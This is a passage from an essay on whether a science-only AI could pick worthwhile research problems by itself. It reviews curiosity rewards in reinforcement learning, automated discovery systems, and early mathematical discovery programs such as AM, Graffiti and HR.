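Hindsight, TRACES, and Comroe and Dripps all began with successes, so they can't show how often undirected research leads to useful results. That would require knowing how much undirected research was done, including the work that led nowhere.

Suppose researchers trace a group of innovations to 100 key events, and find that 70 came from curiosity and 30 from a practical mission. If scientists had carried out 1,400 curiosity-led projects and 300 mission-led ones, then 5 per cent of the curiosity-led projects and 10 per cent of the mission-led ones would have produced a key event. If they had carried out 700 and 600, the rates would be reversed. The tracing would be identical in both cases, so it cannot show which kind of project is more likely to produce a key event. Flexner could have told the same stories in either case. A tracing also cannot show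 whether someone with a practical aim would have made the same discovery a few years later.

Hindsight's staff knew they had no control group. They explained that failures are extremely hard to define, citing the Navaho missile, which never became operational but produced a great deal of useful technology. They added that disproving a hypothesis may be as valuable as confirming one. These are fair points, but the yield of the research is still unknown.

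Large databases have since made it possible to start from the research instead. Danielle Li, Pierre Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat, in *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (2017), linked grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made over 27 years to later patents. About 10 per cent of the grants led directly to a patent, and about 30 per cent produced an article that a later patent cited. They found no systematic relationship between how basic or applied a grant was and how likely patents were to cite it.

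This is better evidence than any of the tracings, because the sample includes grants that came to nothing. But the NIH exists to improve health, and even its most basic grants were chosen by panels of scientists who know this and have some idea of what might matter to medicine. Patent citations are also a rough proxy for usefulness, because applicants and examiners cite papers for legal as well as intellectual reasons, and plenty of patents never become products.

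Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, in *The Dual Frontier* (2017), studied 4.8 million US patents and 32 million research articles from all of science. They measured the distance between patents and articles by the shortest chain of citations, so an article that a patent cites is one step away, an article cited only by that article is two steps away, and so on. Eighty per cent of articles with at least one citation connected forward to a patent, and 61 per cent of patents connected back to an article. Connected patents and articles were typically two to four steps apart.

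The 80 per cent figure gives Flexner some support, since it suggests that little of the science that other scientists take up is unconnected to technology. But a chain of citations can be long and its links weak. A biologist may cite a statistics paper for one formula, and an inventor may cite the biologist for an unrelated reason. The measure also doesn't capture motive. An article one step from a patent might have come from pure curiosity, while one written in an attempt to cure malaria might be four steps away.

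### Pasteur's answer

Stokes thought the whole debate rested on a mistake in Bush's picture, which places research on a line between understanding and use, so that a scientist who moves towards use must move away from understanding. In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), he replaced the line with two separate questions, whether the researcher seeks fundamental understanding and whether considerations of use influence the choice of work. His example of seeking understanding without considering use is Niels Bohr, working out the structure of the atom. His example of the reverse is Thomas Edison, who wanted working electric light and discouraged his staff from pursuing the science behind it. Pasteur pursued both, because he helped brewers and farmers by establishing what microbes do.

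Some of the counts look different under this scheme. Hindsight's teams identified four sets of scientific events on which many weapons relied: information and filter theory, the components of inertial guidance, rocket engines and propellants, and transistor technology. Most of that work was independent of any particular weapon, but the people guiding it were acutely aware of the problems that design engineers faced. Attributing the work to either curiosity or need alone would therefore misdescribe it.

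Applied to a machine, the scheme separates choosing a research area from choosing questions within it, two decisions that a debate about motives treats as one. Need can determine the area, such as why beer goes sour, while curiosity guides the choice of questions. A science-only AI could work in an area chosen by people and still choose many of the questions itself. This is less freedom than Flexner wanted for scientists, but the evidence for it is better, since the NIH grants and much of Hindsight's most valuable science were of this kind.

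### Would the record hold for a machine?

Flexner's more ambitious claim was that nobody needs to pick the area. Even if that is true of human scientists, it may be false of machines. Ehrlich's tinkering had no practical aim, but he was a medical student working with human tissue that the university had given him. Someone equally fond of dyes who studied rocks would have done nothing for medicine. Flexner wrote that a "deep instinct" guided Ehrlich but did not say where it came from. Presumably some of it came from his teachers and fellow students, who had opinions about which questions were worth pursuing. A science-only AI will not have had that upbringing, even if a programmer writes a rule to make it curious.

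Flexner's mathematical cases are harder to explain by need. Concern for human welfare does not seem to have led Carl Friedrich Gauss to non-Euclidean geometry, which Einstein later used in his theory of relativity, or mathematicians to group theory. Standards internal to mathematics seem to have been enough to guide this work, and a machine might share them. But these two cases are famous because physicists found a use for them. Mathematicians of the same period developed other structures that nobody outside mathematics has used, and nobody has counted those.

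Disagreement among scientists also helped. Hindsight's teams investigated several important contributions that had come from outside the circle of recognised experts. In each case the researcher's peers knew about his approach but doubted its merit, and he left the group and found funding elsewhere. In at least four cases the rejected idea eventually became the dominant technology. The teams concluded that every field needs several independent sources of funding. A thousand copies of one AI system would not disagree in this way unless its developers made the copies judge differently.

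Finally, the person who satisfied their curiosity was often not the person who saw the use. Weigert saw the use of Ehrlich's stains, and Marconi saw the use of Hertz's waves. The same thing happened in one of Hindsight's own events. In October 1957, William Guier and George Weiffenbach of Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory began listening to the radio signal from Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The pitch of the signal shifted as the satellite passed, and within six months they had a way to calculate its whole orbit from a single pass. Their colleague Frank McClure knew that the Navy needed to determine the positions of its Polaris submarines. He realised that the calculation could be reversed, so that a submarine that knew the satellite's orbit could work out its own position. This led to the Navy's navigation satellites.

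A science-only AI could do what Guier and Weiffenbach did and leave McClure's part to people, who know what they need. The difficulty is that people would have to sort so many results. Suppose a machine produced 100,000 results, one in a thousand was useful, and an expert could judge each in an hour. Sorting them would take about fifty working years and yield 100 useful results. That is six months of an expert's time for each, which would be well worth it. But an hour is often far too short. Marconi's radio came three decades after Maxwell's theory, and McClure saw the use of an orbit calculation because he was already thinking about the submarine problem. The rate of one in a thousand is also invented, and finding the real rate would require testing a machine's curiosity, since all the existing evidence is about people's.

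## Can curiosity alone, with no reference to people, pick good problems?

Researchers have built curious machines since about 1990, mostly in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. The reward usually comes from outside, like the score in a video game, but a system can also compute an intrinsic reward from its own learning or from the novelty of what it observes. Under a definition in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, an activity is intrinsically motivating if its interest comes mainly from comparing information from different stimuli, "independently of their semantics". A machine that followed such a reward could decide what to study without knowing what it meant to people, so intrinsic rewards are the obvious candidate for a science-only AI that picks its own problems.

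### Prediction error

The simplest intrinsic reward pays for surprise. The agent has a model that predicts what it will observe after each action, and it earns more the further the prediction is from what happens:

reward = ‖predicted observation − actual observation‖²

The double bars stand for the distance between the two. Over time the agent learns to take the actions that produce the largest errors. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber used a reward of this kind in 1990. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he says the early work optimistically assumed that a predictor will improve wherever its error is high.

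Prediction errors can also stay high because there is nothing to learn. Schmidhuber's example is a screen full of white noise, where no amount of study makes the next frame predictable. An agent that seeks prediction error would watch it forever, which researchers call the noisy TV problem. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) describes a more dangerous version, in which a robot keeps running fast into a wall because it can never predict exactly how it will bounce.

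### Learning progress

The usual remedy is to pay for the fall in error. Oudeyer and his co-authors define learning progress as

reward = average error a little earlier − average error now

where both averages cover several recent predictions about the same kind of activity. In their robots the two averages were typically 15 predictions apart.

Suppose an agent practises three activities and records its error at the start and end of each. The numbers are invented.

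| Activity | Error at start | Error at end | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Pure noise | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Learnable process | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

An agent that seeks prediction error starts with the learnable process, where the error is largest. As it learns, the error falls, and once it drops below 0.50 the noise gives a larger error. The agent then moves to the noise after making only a third of the improvement in the table, and it never has a reason to leave. An agent that seeks learning progress gets no reward from the noise or the fixed pattern, so it stays with the learnable process until its error stops falling.

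The agent must compare its errors only within the same kind of activity. If it compared its latest errors with its previous ones regardless of activity, switching from the noise to the fixed pattern would cut its error from 0.50 to 0.02 and count as a gain of 0.48, more than it could gain by learning anything. Oudeyer and colleagues avoided this by having their robot divide its experience into regions and keep a separate record of errors for each. They put the robot on a baby's play mat with objects it could learn to manipulate. It started with what was easy to learn, then moved to harder things, and it avoided situations where it could learn nothing. Nobody had programmed that order, though people had chosen the mat and the objects.

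### Compression progress

Schmidhuber's later theory replaces error with length. Any regularity in a body of data makes it possible to store the data in fewer bits, and the agent's reward is the number of bits it saves when it finds a better way of compressing everything it has observed:

reward = length of the history under the old compressor − length of the same history under the new one

The compressed length includes the rule and whatever the rule fails to explain. Suppose a record of falling objects takes up a million bits. If an agent finds a law that takes 2,000 bits to write down and leaves 600,000 bits of unexplained detail, its reward is the 398,000 bits saved. Schmidhuber's example is Newton's law of gravity, a short piece of code that compresses many observations of apples and other objects. A dark room gives no reward because the agent can already compress it almost completely,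 and white noise gives none because the agent can never compress it.

He applies the same formula to art, music and jokes, which he thinks people enjoy for revealing regularities they hadn't noticed before. He also reports grinning at himself in the mirror whenever his juggling improved.

The reward always depends on the learner, since no general method can find the shortest description of any given data. For example, a simple statistical learner will never predict the next digit of π better than chance, although a very short program computes every digit.

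### Expected information gain

A scientist who is deciding which experiment to run needs an estimate of what she will learn before she learns it. Expected information gain supplies one. The agent assigns probabilities to a set of hypotheses h, and for each possible experiment a it works out how far each possible result y would shift them:

EIG(a) = Σ P(y | a) × D( P(h | a, y) ‖ P(h) )

The sum runs over the possible results. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Statisticians have long used this idea to design experiments, and Schmidhuber and his colleagues used the same divergence as a curiosity reward in 1995.

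Suppose two explanations of an alloy's magnetism are equally likely. One experiment gives a positive result 90 per cent of the time if the first explanation is true and 10 per cent of the time if the second is. Either result leaves the agent 90 per cent sure of one explanation, a gain of 0.53 bits of information. Another experiment comes out positive half the time under both explanations. Nobody can predict its result, but the agent gains no information about which explanation is right, because either result leaves the two equally likely.

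This calculation shows which experiment on the alloy is better, but not whether the alloy is worth studying. Someone or something has to supply the hypotheses first. The calculation also gives 0.53 bits about the alloy the same value as 0.53 bits about whether a vaccine works.

### What curious agents did in games

Most tests of intrinsic rewards have used video games. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) kept prediction error as the reward but changed what the agent had to predict. They trained a network to work out, from two successive images, which action the agent had taken between them. To do this, the network does not need to represent things that the agent's actions do not affect, such as leaves moving in a breeze. The agent had to predict only what the network represented, so it got no reward for failing to predict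 the leaves.

With this reward alone, the agent crossed more than 30 per cent of the first level of Super Mario Bros. and learned to kill or dodge enemies. In a maze built from the game Doom, the team placed the goal about 350 steps from the start and added a reward for reaching it. The curious agent scored perfectly in 66 per cent of runs, while an agent without curiosity never succeeded. In an easier version of the maze, the team replaced 40 per cent of the agent's view with white noise. The curious agent still scored perfectly, while one that predicted raw pixels did much worse.

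Pathak and his co-authors want the agent to ignore whatever it cannot control and is not affected by. A scientist could not use that filter everywhere, because it would exclude most distant galaxies. The agent also stopped making progress in Mario at a pit 38 per cent of the way through the level. Clearing the pit takes a specific sequence of 15 to 20 key presses, and an agent that falls in gets no indication that anything lies beyond it. Some research similarly takes years of work before the first result.

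*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested agents driven by curiosity alone in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agents received neither the score nor the signal that a game had ended, because that signal can reveal what the designers wanted. In Breakout, an agent can score well just by trying to stay alive. In 75 per cent of the Atari games, curious agents that used Pathak's filter still scored more points than agents acting at random. In some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent could do worse than a random one.

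The 75 per cent figure suggests that curiosity can lead an agent to things people value even when the agent doesn't know what people value. But Burda and colleagues offer an explanation that weakens this inference. Game designers are good at arranging a game so that players who do well keep meeting new things. The agents knew nothing about people, but they were exploring worlds that people had built. Nobody designed the natural world so that interesting regularities lead to useful ones, although the scientists Flexner admired found that they sometimes do.

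Burda's team put a noisy television in a maze and let the agent control it. Pathak's filter removes noise that the agent can't influence, but here the agent's own actions changed the picture, so it could earn curiosity rewards without progressing through the maze.

### Curiosity in mathematics and science

Minimo (Gabriel Poesia and colleagues, 2024) uses an intrinsic reward in mathematics. Its network has read no human text and starts from the axioms of a small area, such as arithmetic. It makes up conjectures, tries to prove them, and learns to aim for those it can barely prove. As its proving improves, it has to find harder ones. This resembles Polanyi's rule that scientists should choose problems neither too hard nor too easy for them, and Minimo shows that a machine can follow such a rule without a human example to copy. But difficulty is a poor guide to importance, because it is easy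 to write a complicated logical statement that is hard to prove and of no use to any mathematician. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) also use an intrinsic reward for mathematical concepts, but they tune it to rediscover a preset list of well-known ones.

The most informative test on scientific data is *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025). The system receives a dataset but no question. It proposes a hypothesis, writes and runs code to test it, and earns a reward if the result reverses its belief. It measures this belief by asking a language model, GPT-4o, many times whether the hypothesis is true, both before and after showing it the result. If the model answered yes in eight of ten tries before and one of ten after, the estimated belief would fall from 0.75 to 0.45, which counts as a surprise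 because it crosses 0.5. A search procedure then decides which line of hypotheses to extend, favouring those that have produced surprises but still trying others.

The team ran the system on 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, with a budget of 500 hypotheses for each. It found 5 to 29 per cent more surprises than other search strategies with the same reward. People with postgraduate science degrees judged hypotheses from four of the datasets, and found 67 per cent of the system's surprises surprising too. When the reward was instead the language model's direct answer to whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful, the figure was between 11 and 21 per cent.

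This is good evidence that a reward based on changes in belief can find results that surprise people, but weaker evidence that it can find results that matter. The judges' ratings were almost the same for all four rewards, from 0.73 to 0.76 for interest and from 0.78 to 0.80 for usefulness. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness are too subjective to guide the search. Another possible explanation for the similar ratings is that people had already chosen the datasets, which cover subjects such as mortgages, fertility and Alzheimer's disease. A hypothesis about Alzheimer's disease is likely to interest somebody whichever reward led to it.

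The experiment also doesn't show what a science-only AI would do. GPT-4o learned from human writing, so it is probably surprised by similar things to people. An AI trained only on data and equations would form its own beliefs, and there is no obvious reason to expect that two-thirds of what surprised it would also surprise people.

Other recent systems choose experiments within a problem. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) presents a method that builds competing hypotheses about a hidden mechanism, finds where their predictions differ and runs the experiments that separate them. Its benchmark allows a fixed number of experiments on a simulated system, and people decided in advance what there was to find. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) treats self-driving laboratories, in which software plans experiments and robots carry them out, as a natural place to apply the same mathematics.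 In 2023, Szymanski and colleagues reported on one such laboratory, which was working towards target compounds. The paper argues that, after a correction in Nature, readers should take that work as having made target compounds, not as a settled discovery of 43 new materials.

Many of the newer systems are not curious in the older sense. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, argue that agents built on language models vary their guesses without updating any model of what they are studying. They describe two agents investigating a new material. One generates a variety of hypotheses and tests them in arbitrary order. The other predicts the result of each possible experiment under rival hypotheses, runs the most informative one and revises its hypotheses before choosing again. Only the second is curious on their definition. For open-ended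 curiosity, they also require the agent to decide for itself what to investigate. An agent that designs experiments in a field that people gave it doesn't meet this requirement, and neither do LLM-AutoSciLab and the self-driving laboratory with its targets.

### Learnable but worthless

An agent rewarded for learning progress, compression progress or information gain would stop watching the white noise, but it could keep watching a television that showed an endless supply of easy puzzles. It would make real progress on each kind of puzzle, and after mastering one it could get more reward from the next. The world has plenty of puzzles like this. A machine could learn how one particular door creaks at different temperatures. It could also find the short program that generates a stream of pseudorandom numbers, which only look random, and this would save an enormous number of bits without helping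 anybody.

The reward also depends on what the learner already knows. In Schmidhuber's theory, data are interesting only relative to a particular observer at a particular time. He suggests that Schönberg's twelve-tone music appeals more to listeners who have studied its rules. A machine that started with no knowledge of chemistry would earn a large reward for rediscovering the periodic table, though people would gain nothing. Giving it everything chemists already know would stop it from repeating old discoveries, but it would still have no way to tell which new ones were worth making.

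An agent that considers only the tasks it could learn still faces countless dull ones, many of them slight variations on tasks it has already mastered. OMNI, a method that Jenny Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2023, addresses this problem by using a language model to pick out the learnable tasks that are interesting. The model can do this because it learned from human writing. OMNI-EPIC, a 2024 sequel, also uses a language model to write the code for new simulated tasks, so it can keep generating them.

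OMNI stands for "open-endedness via models of human notions of interestingness", so its designers were open about adding a model of human interest. That is a reasonable fix for most AI systems, but a science-only AI is meant to lack such a model. The model's answers may also not be very reliable. Agarwal and his co-authors point out that human scientists often disagree about what is interesting, so an automated imitation of their judgement has no stable target. Mathematicians may agree more, but Gangloff (2026) notes in *What makes a theorem interesting?* that every single proxy for their interest, including compression, has obvious counterexamples.

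### Would a broad learner find the fundamental laws first?

Defenders of curiosity can reply that worthless regularities compress little data. A pattern in a door's creak compresses data about one door, while Newton's law of gravity compresses data about apples, tides and planets. A learner that observed enough of the world would therefore get far more reward from fundamental laws than from trivia, and would be drawn to those laws without anyone telling it that they matter. The laws would then help with whatever people wanted to do. Schmidhuber assumes something similar when he says that, in realistic worlds, a better explanation of the past can only help to predict the future and to solve problems set from outside.

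This reply is partly right. The breadth of a law is part of what Polanyi meant by systematic importance and close to what Weinberg meant by scientific merit. Neither criterion requires knowledge of human welfare. For fundamental physics, and perhaps parts of mathematics, compression progress may be a reasonable proxy for what scientists already value.

But the learner might not find the fundamental laws first. Schmidhuber's agent avoids regularities that take more effort to find than others do, and small ones usually take less. A learner that planned only a short way ahead could spend a very long time studying doors. To pass up easy rewards for a distant law, it would need to plan much further ahead, and a curious machine that plans over years raises safety questions.

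The number of bits saved also depends on how much data there is, which has little to do with importance. Suppose a camera above a car park records a million bits a second. A better model of how shadows move across the tarmac might save a tenth of that, or about 8.6 billion bits a day. But if 500 patients take a new drug and we record only whether each one recovers, a perfect theory of who recovers can save at most 500 bits. Schmidhuber cites general relativity as further compression progress after Newton, but it too saved very few bits on the data available in 1915, when the best-known observation that it explained and Newton's theory did not was a slight drift in Mercury's orbit.

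Even a learner that found the fundamental laws first would have to decide what to do next. Physicists have long known the equations that govern the atoms in a parasite or a fertiliser catalyst, but this alone has not produced a cure or a cheaper catalyst. Many of the problems that people most want solved are about particular cases. In the invented example of three problems, a learner driven only by compression has no reason to choose the parasite that infects ten million people over the odd alloy.

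People could steer such a machine by choosing what it observes. Given hospital records, it would look for regularities in illness, and given telescope images, it would look for them in galaxies. It would need no model of anyone's wishes to do either. But whoever chose the data would have made Weinberg's choice between fields for it, and a machine given hospital records would also learn a good deal about people.

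## How did the early discovery programs decide what was interesting?

Mathematics should be the easiest field for a machine that chooses its own problems, because it needs no laboratory and nobody has to decide what to observe. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, several researchers wrote programs that invented mathematical concepts and proposed conjectures about them. Such a program can invent concepts forever, and nearly all of them will be worthless, so the programmer has to give it an interestingness measure, a rule that scores concepts or conjectures by how worth pursuing they are. How far these programs chose for themselves depends on whether the standard for what was interesting came from the programmer's rules, the concepts the program started with, or a person who read the output.

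### AM and its agenda

Douglas Lenat's Stanford doctoral thesis, *AM* (1976), described a program of the same name that imitated the way mathematicians develop a theory. Lenat wanted a field whose activities had no specific goal and required no command of natural language. AM began with 115 elementary concepts, such as sets, union and equality, and had no built-in knowledge of numbers or proof. It stored each concept as a record with about 25 slots for information such as its definition, examples and worth. Most slots started out blank.

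AM spent its time filling in slots and checking them. It could face 4,000 blank slots at once, and each took ten or twenty seconds of computing, so it could attempt only a small fraction of them. To choose, it kept an agenda of proposed tasks, each with a list of reasons for doing it and a number for the strength of each reason, and it always carried out the top task. About 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, proposed the tasks and supplied the reasons. A task's priority was proportional to

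√(R₁² + R₂² + …) × (0.2 × worth of the action + 0.3 × worth of the slot + 0.5 × worth of the concept)

where each R is the strength of one reason. Three reasons with strengths of 200, 100 and 100 give about 245 for the first factor, so weak reasons added little to a strong one. Lenat's experiments showed that the exact formula hardly mattered. He concluded that AM's intelligence lay in the numbers attached to the reasons, and these came from the heuristics. As he put it in a footnote, AM counted a reason as good if and only if a heuristic rule had told it so.

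Colton, Bundy and Walsh, in *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery*, a survey of five such programs from 2000, paraphrase some of the heuristics that AM used to score concepts:

- A concept is interesting if there are interesting conjectures about it.
- A concept is dull if several attempts have produced few examples of it.
- A concept is more interesting if AM has derived it in more than one way.
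- A combination of two functions is interesting if it has an interesting property that neither function has alone.

Lenat wrote these rules to reproduce mathematicians' judgement, so they are a small summary of mathematicians' taste, even though none of them refers to human needs or is meant to predict what a person will think.

### From sets to prime numbers

AM's best-known line of work began with equality. It found so few pairs of equal sets that a heuristic led it to loosen the concept to "has the same length as". From this AM developed the natural numbers, then multiplication, and then the divisors of a number. Its 65th task was to collect examples of divisors.

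Following a heuristic to look at extreme cases, AM then considered numbers with very few divisors. It found none with zero divisors and only 1 with exactly one. It found 24 numbers with two divisors, with no obvious pattern among them, and 11 with three, all of them perfect squares, such as 49. AM then took the square roots of these squares, and every root had exactly two divisors. It estimated the odds of a coincidence at below one in a thousand. It raised the score of numbers with two divisors from 100 to 600, and Lenat named them "Primes".

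AM then conjectured that every number above 1 is the product of a unique collection of primes, and predicted that this might be very useful. It also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and predicted that this would be "cute but useless". AM used the same rule for both predictions. It had found the primes by looking at extremes of division, so it expected conjectures that linked primes to division or multiplication to be useful, but Goldbach's conjecture links them to addition. Lenat thought AM was right about both. But mathematicians have been trying to prove Goldbach's conjecture since the eighteenth century, so they evidently find it interesting whether or not it is useful.

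Lenat's part in these discoveries is hard to measure. He wrote that AM made them by itself while a person watched, and that in the printed example the user never redirected it. But Colton and colleagues point out that a user told AM that a concept was interesting by naming it. Of the 43 heuristics that scored concepts, 33 based the score on interest already assigned elsewhere, so one expression of interest could spread widely. A run produced only about 170 new concepts, so naming a few of them could shape much of the run.

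The score for primes had already risen before Lenat named them, which suggests that AM would have pursued them anyway. But AM found no pattern in another concept, numbers that are the sum of two primes in only one way, and was about to drop it. When a user repeated the session and told AM to continue, it found that adding 2 to any odd prime gives such a number.

### Why AM stalled

AM did worse the further it got from its starting concepts. It defined exponentiation but abandoned it after finding no obvious properties. It never mastered remainders or greatest common divisors, and its progress in number theory stopped. Lenat explained that heuristics are often "compiled hindsight". A good rule for judging ideas about sets sums up what people learned by working on them. AM had no such rules for the numbers it had just invented, and could not write them.

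Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, found a more specific fault in AM while partly rebuilding it. AM had reached numbers through a heuristic called CANONIZE, which replaced every item in a list with the same token, so that any two lists of equal length became identical. The heuristic could recognise only a handful of relations between lists, and its output had too little structure for it to work on again, so it worked only once. Haase adds that AM had produced only a special kind of list. Lenat connected it to the idea of number when he named the concept "Numbers".

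Lenat's remedy was Eurisko, a successor that treated heuristics as concepts it could invent, test and modify. In *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, Lenat (1983) hoped that such programs would be most useful in new fields, where there are no human experts yet to supply the rules. In his model, a program gathers examples, looks for patterns, tests hypotheses and defines new terms. Occasionally it turns what it has learned from past results into a new heuristic, and more rarely it changes how it represents its knowledge.

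That proved much harder than Lenat expected. He later said that Eurisko produced nothing good for its first five years. It made progress after he replaced the language it used to express heuristics with one in which a small change to a heuristic usually gave another meaningful heuristic. This redesign, which the program had not managed itself, probably did the most to make Eurisko work. Lenat also reported that the program often prompted a person for better names for its concepts.

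Eurisko's most famous success was in a space-combat game called Traveller. In 1981 it designed a fleet of 96 ships, most of them stationary and lightly armoured, that won the game's American championship. Eurisko won again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. The rules defined winning, so Eurisko did not need a standard of its own. Lenat also saw that a program which learns from a simulation cannot discover anything the simulation leaves out. It could run any number of experiments in a simulator built on Newton's physics and never discover relativity.

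### Was the standard in the rules or the language?

In *AM*, a critique of Lenat's thesis, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) called the program's techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". Some of the published rules relied on phrases such as "structurally similar" that Lenat had not defined, and code he had not explained might have done some of the work. If so, readers of the thesis could not tell whether AM's standard of interest was general or whether Lenat had tuned it to reach results he already knew.

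Lenat accepted many of the details. He said that the roughly 240 rules in the thesis corresponded to about 150 in the code, some of them very large, and that he had not described them adequately. But he had some evidence against tuning. He had refused to add any heuristic that could help in only one situation. When he gave AM a couple of dozen concepts from plane geometry, it was almost as productive as with sets and numbers. That makes it unlikely that the rules worked only for arithmetic, though he had written them knowing what good elementary mathematics looks like.

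Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* gave a different explanation, based on how AM represented concepts. AM stored them as short programs in Lisp, a programming language with close ties to mathematics. For example, a Lisp program can test whether two lists are equal by comparing their first items and then applying itself to the rest of each list. Deleting the comparison leaves a test of whether the lists have the same length, which is close to the idea of number. In a language less suited to mathematics, deleting part of a program would usually produce nonsense. Lenat conceded that any system that generated enough short Lisp programs would produce some that an observer could read as equally sophisticated mathematics.

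On this account, much of the judgement about what was worth exploring was already in Lisp before AM applied any heuristics, because people had designed the language around ideas that mathematicians had found fruitful. Lisp therefore gave AM a very mild, implicit model of humans, which contained information about what mathematicians had cared about but almost nothing about their psychology.

GT, a program Susan Epstein wrote in 1987 to explore graph theory, is a more explicit example of the same thing. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them. GT described each kind of graph with starting cases, a way of adding to them, and constraints. Epstein proved that this format could express 42 concepts that graph theorists already considered interesting.

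### Graffiti

Siemion Fajtlowicz's 1988 program Graffiti achieved much more than AM, although it did much less. According to Colton and colleagues, more than 60 papers in graph theory investigated its conjectures. It worked with invariants, which are numbers that describe a graph and stay the same however we draw it. One is the chromatic number, the fewest colours needed to colour the nodes so that no two joined nodes share a colour. Graffiti generated conjectures that one invariant, or the sum of several, never exceeds another, and checked them against its stored graphs.

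One conjecture is that a graph's chromatic number plus its radius is at most the largest number of lines meeting at any node, plus the number of nodes where that many lines meet. The radius is the smallest number of steps within which some node can reach every other. Four nodes joined in a row need two colours and have a radius of 2, and two lines meet at each of the two inner nodes. Both sides equal 4, so the conjecture holds for this graph.

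Vast numbers of true inequalities are pointless, so Fajtlowicz needed a way to choose which ones his program Graffiti should keep. The beagle heuristic threw out obvious ones, such as the statement that a number is no greater than itself plus 1. The dalmatian heuristic kept a new upper bound on an invariant only if it was tighter than all the earlier ones for at least one stored graph.

| Graph | First bound | Second bound | New bound |
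|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 5 |

Graffiti keeps the new bound because it is tighter than both of the others for graph C. If the new bound for C were 8, Graffiti would discard the conjecture, because the bound would not improve on the existing ones for any graph in the table.

This test requires no knowledge of people, so a science-only AI could use it. But it only measures whether a conjecture adds something to earlier conjectures about the same invariant. People decided which invariants were worth bounding, since Fajtlowicz gave the program well-known ones that graph theorists already cared about. Many are hard to compute, so a good bound saves work. Fajtlowicz also set aside conjectures he could easily prove and sent promising ones to colleagues who might want to work on them. Graffiti's standard of interest therefore came largely from its starting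 concepts and from Fajtlowicz, while the heuristics removed repetition and trivia.

### HR and the refactorable numbers

Simon Colton's HR, on which the later system FERMAT builds, started with less. In group theory, which studies sets whose elements can be combined by a kind of multiplication, it needed only the three axioms that define a group. It stored each concept as a table of examples and applied ten rules to old tables to make new ones. One concept could lead to about 20 others, and any two could combine into a third, so HR had to choose which to develop. It gave each concept a weighted sum of scores, including three that Colton and colleagues describe in detail:

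- Parsimony is higher when the concept's table is smaller.
- Novelty is higher when few other concepts sort the examples into the same groups.
- The complexity score is higher when HR used fewer earlier concepts to build this one.

HR also scored conjectures for surprise. When two concepts had identical tables, it conjectured that their definitions were equivalent. The surprise score was the fraction of the earlier concepts used to build the two definitions that appeared in only one of them. If one definition used four earlier concepts and the other used three, with one in common, then five of the six concepts appeared in only one definition, and the surprise was 5/6. This is a crude measure of what the mathematician John Conway wanted from a good conjecture, that "it should be outrageous".

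HR did best in number theory. It found 14 sequences that were missing from the encyclopedia of integer sequences, a large reference collection. One of them was the refactorable numbers, which are divisible by the number of their own divisors. For example, 12 has six divisors and is divisible by six. It turned out that mathematicians had already defined these numbers in print in 1990. According to the survey, the other 13 sequences were believed to be new.

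The coincidence is some evidence that HR's measures agree with human taste, because HR reached the concept independently of its earlier publication. But the concept is a short step from the idea of a divisor, so a program that favors simple definitions would be likely to find it, as would a person playing with numbers. It was still missing from the encyclopedia several years after publication, so few people can have been looking for it. For HR, "interesting" meant roughly that a concept was easy to define and sorted numbers in an unusual way. The paper called the 14 sequences interesting, and they were new compared with a list that people had compiled. To know how reliable HR's measures were, we would also need to know how many of its highly rated concepts would be of no interest to any mathematician.

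HR's measures of interestingness came from Colton and his colleagues, and the user set the weights before each run. The weights matter because a high score on the same measure can count for or against a concept. Colton and colleagues define applicability as the proportion of a program's examples that a concept fits. Only one even number is prime, so one program might rate even primes as uninteresting because they have so few examples, while another might rate them as interesting because it can conjecture that 2 is the only one. HR's parsimony score favoured concepts with few examples, whereas AM marked them down.

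### Starting from nothing

The survey's fifth program, which Rajiv Bagai and colleagues published in 1993, comes closest to a science-only AI. It started with no concepts and took no guidance from a user during its search. It built up descriptions of diagrams by adding points, lines and relations such as "parallel". After adding each relation, it tried to prove that the resulting diagram was impossible to draw, and it recorded every proof as a theorem. It had no measure of importance beyond avoiding duplicates and proving general theorems before their special cases.

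Bagai's program rediscovered known results, including Euclid's fifth postulate, but Colton and colleagues credit it with no new mathematics. Five programs are too few to show that a program needs human concepts to discover anything people want. AM and GT had human concepts and added nothing new by themselves either, while HR started from bare axioms and added a little. Graffiti had advantages besides human concepts, since a mathematician wrote it and it worked with inequalities that are both useful and hard to prove.

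The survey gives a more general reason to doubt hand-written measures. A program usually has to score an idea as soon as it appears, but mathematicians may not learn what the idea is worth until much later. Fermat's last theorem might have ended up in the appendix of a textbook if it had been easy to prove. Colton and his co-authors therefore advise developers to give a program a definite task when possible, and to use general measures of interest otherwise.

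HR could work either way. In one test, a user gave it the eight different groups with up to six elements and asked for a function that would tell them apart. HR could then score each concept by how closely it matched the correct classification. The function it found counts the ways of choosing three elements, a, b and c, so that a times b is c and b times c is a. For the two groups with four elements, the counts are 8 and 16.

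## Can a machine learn what mathematicians find interesting?

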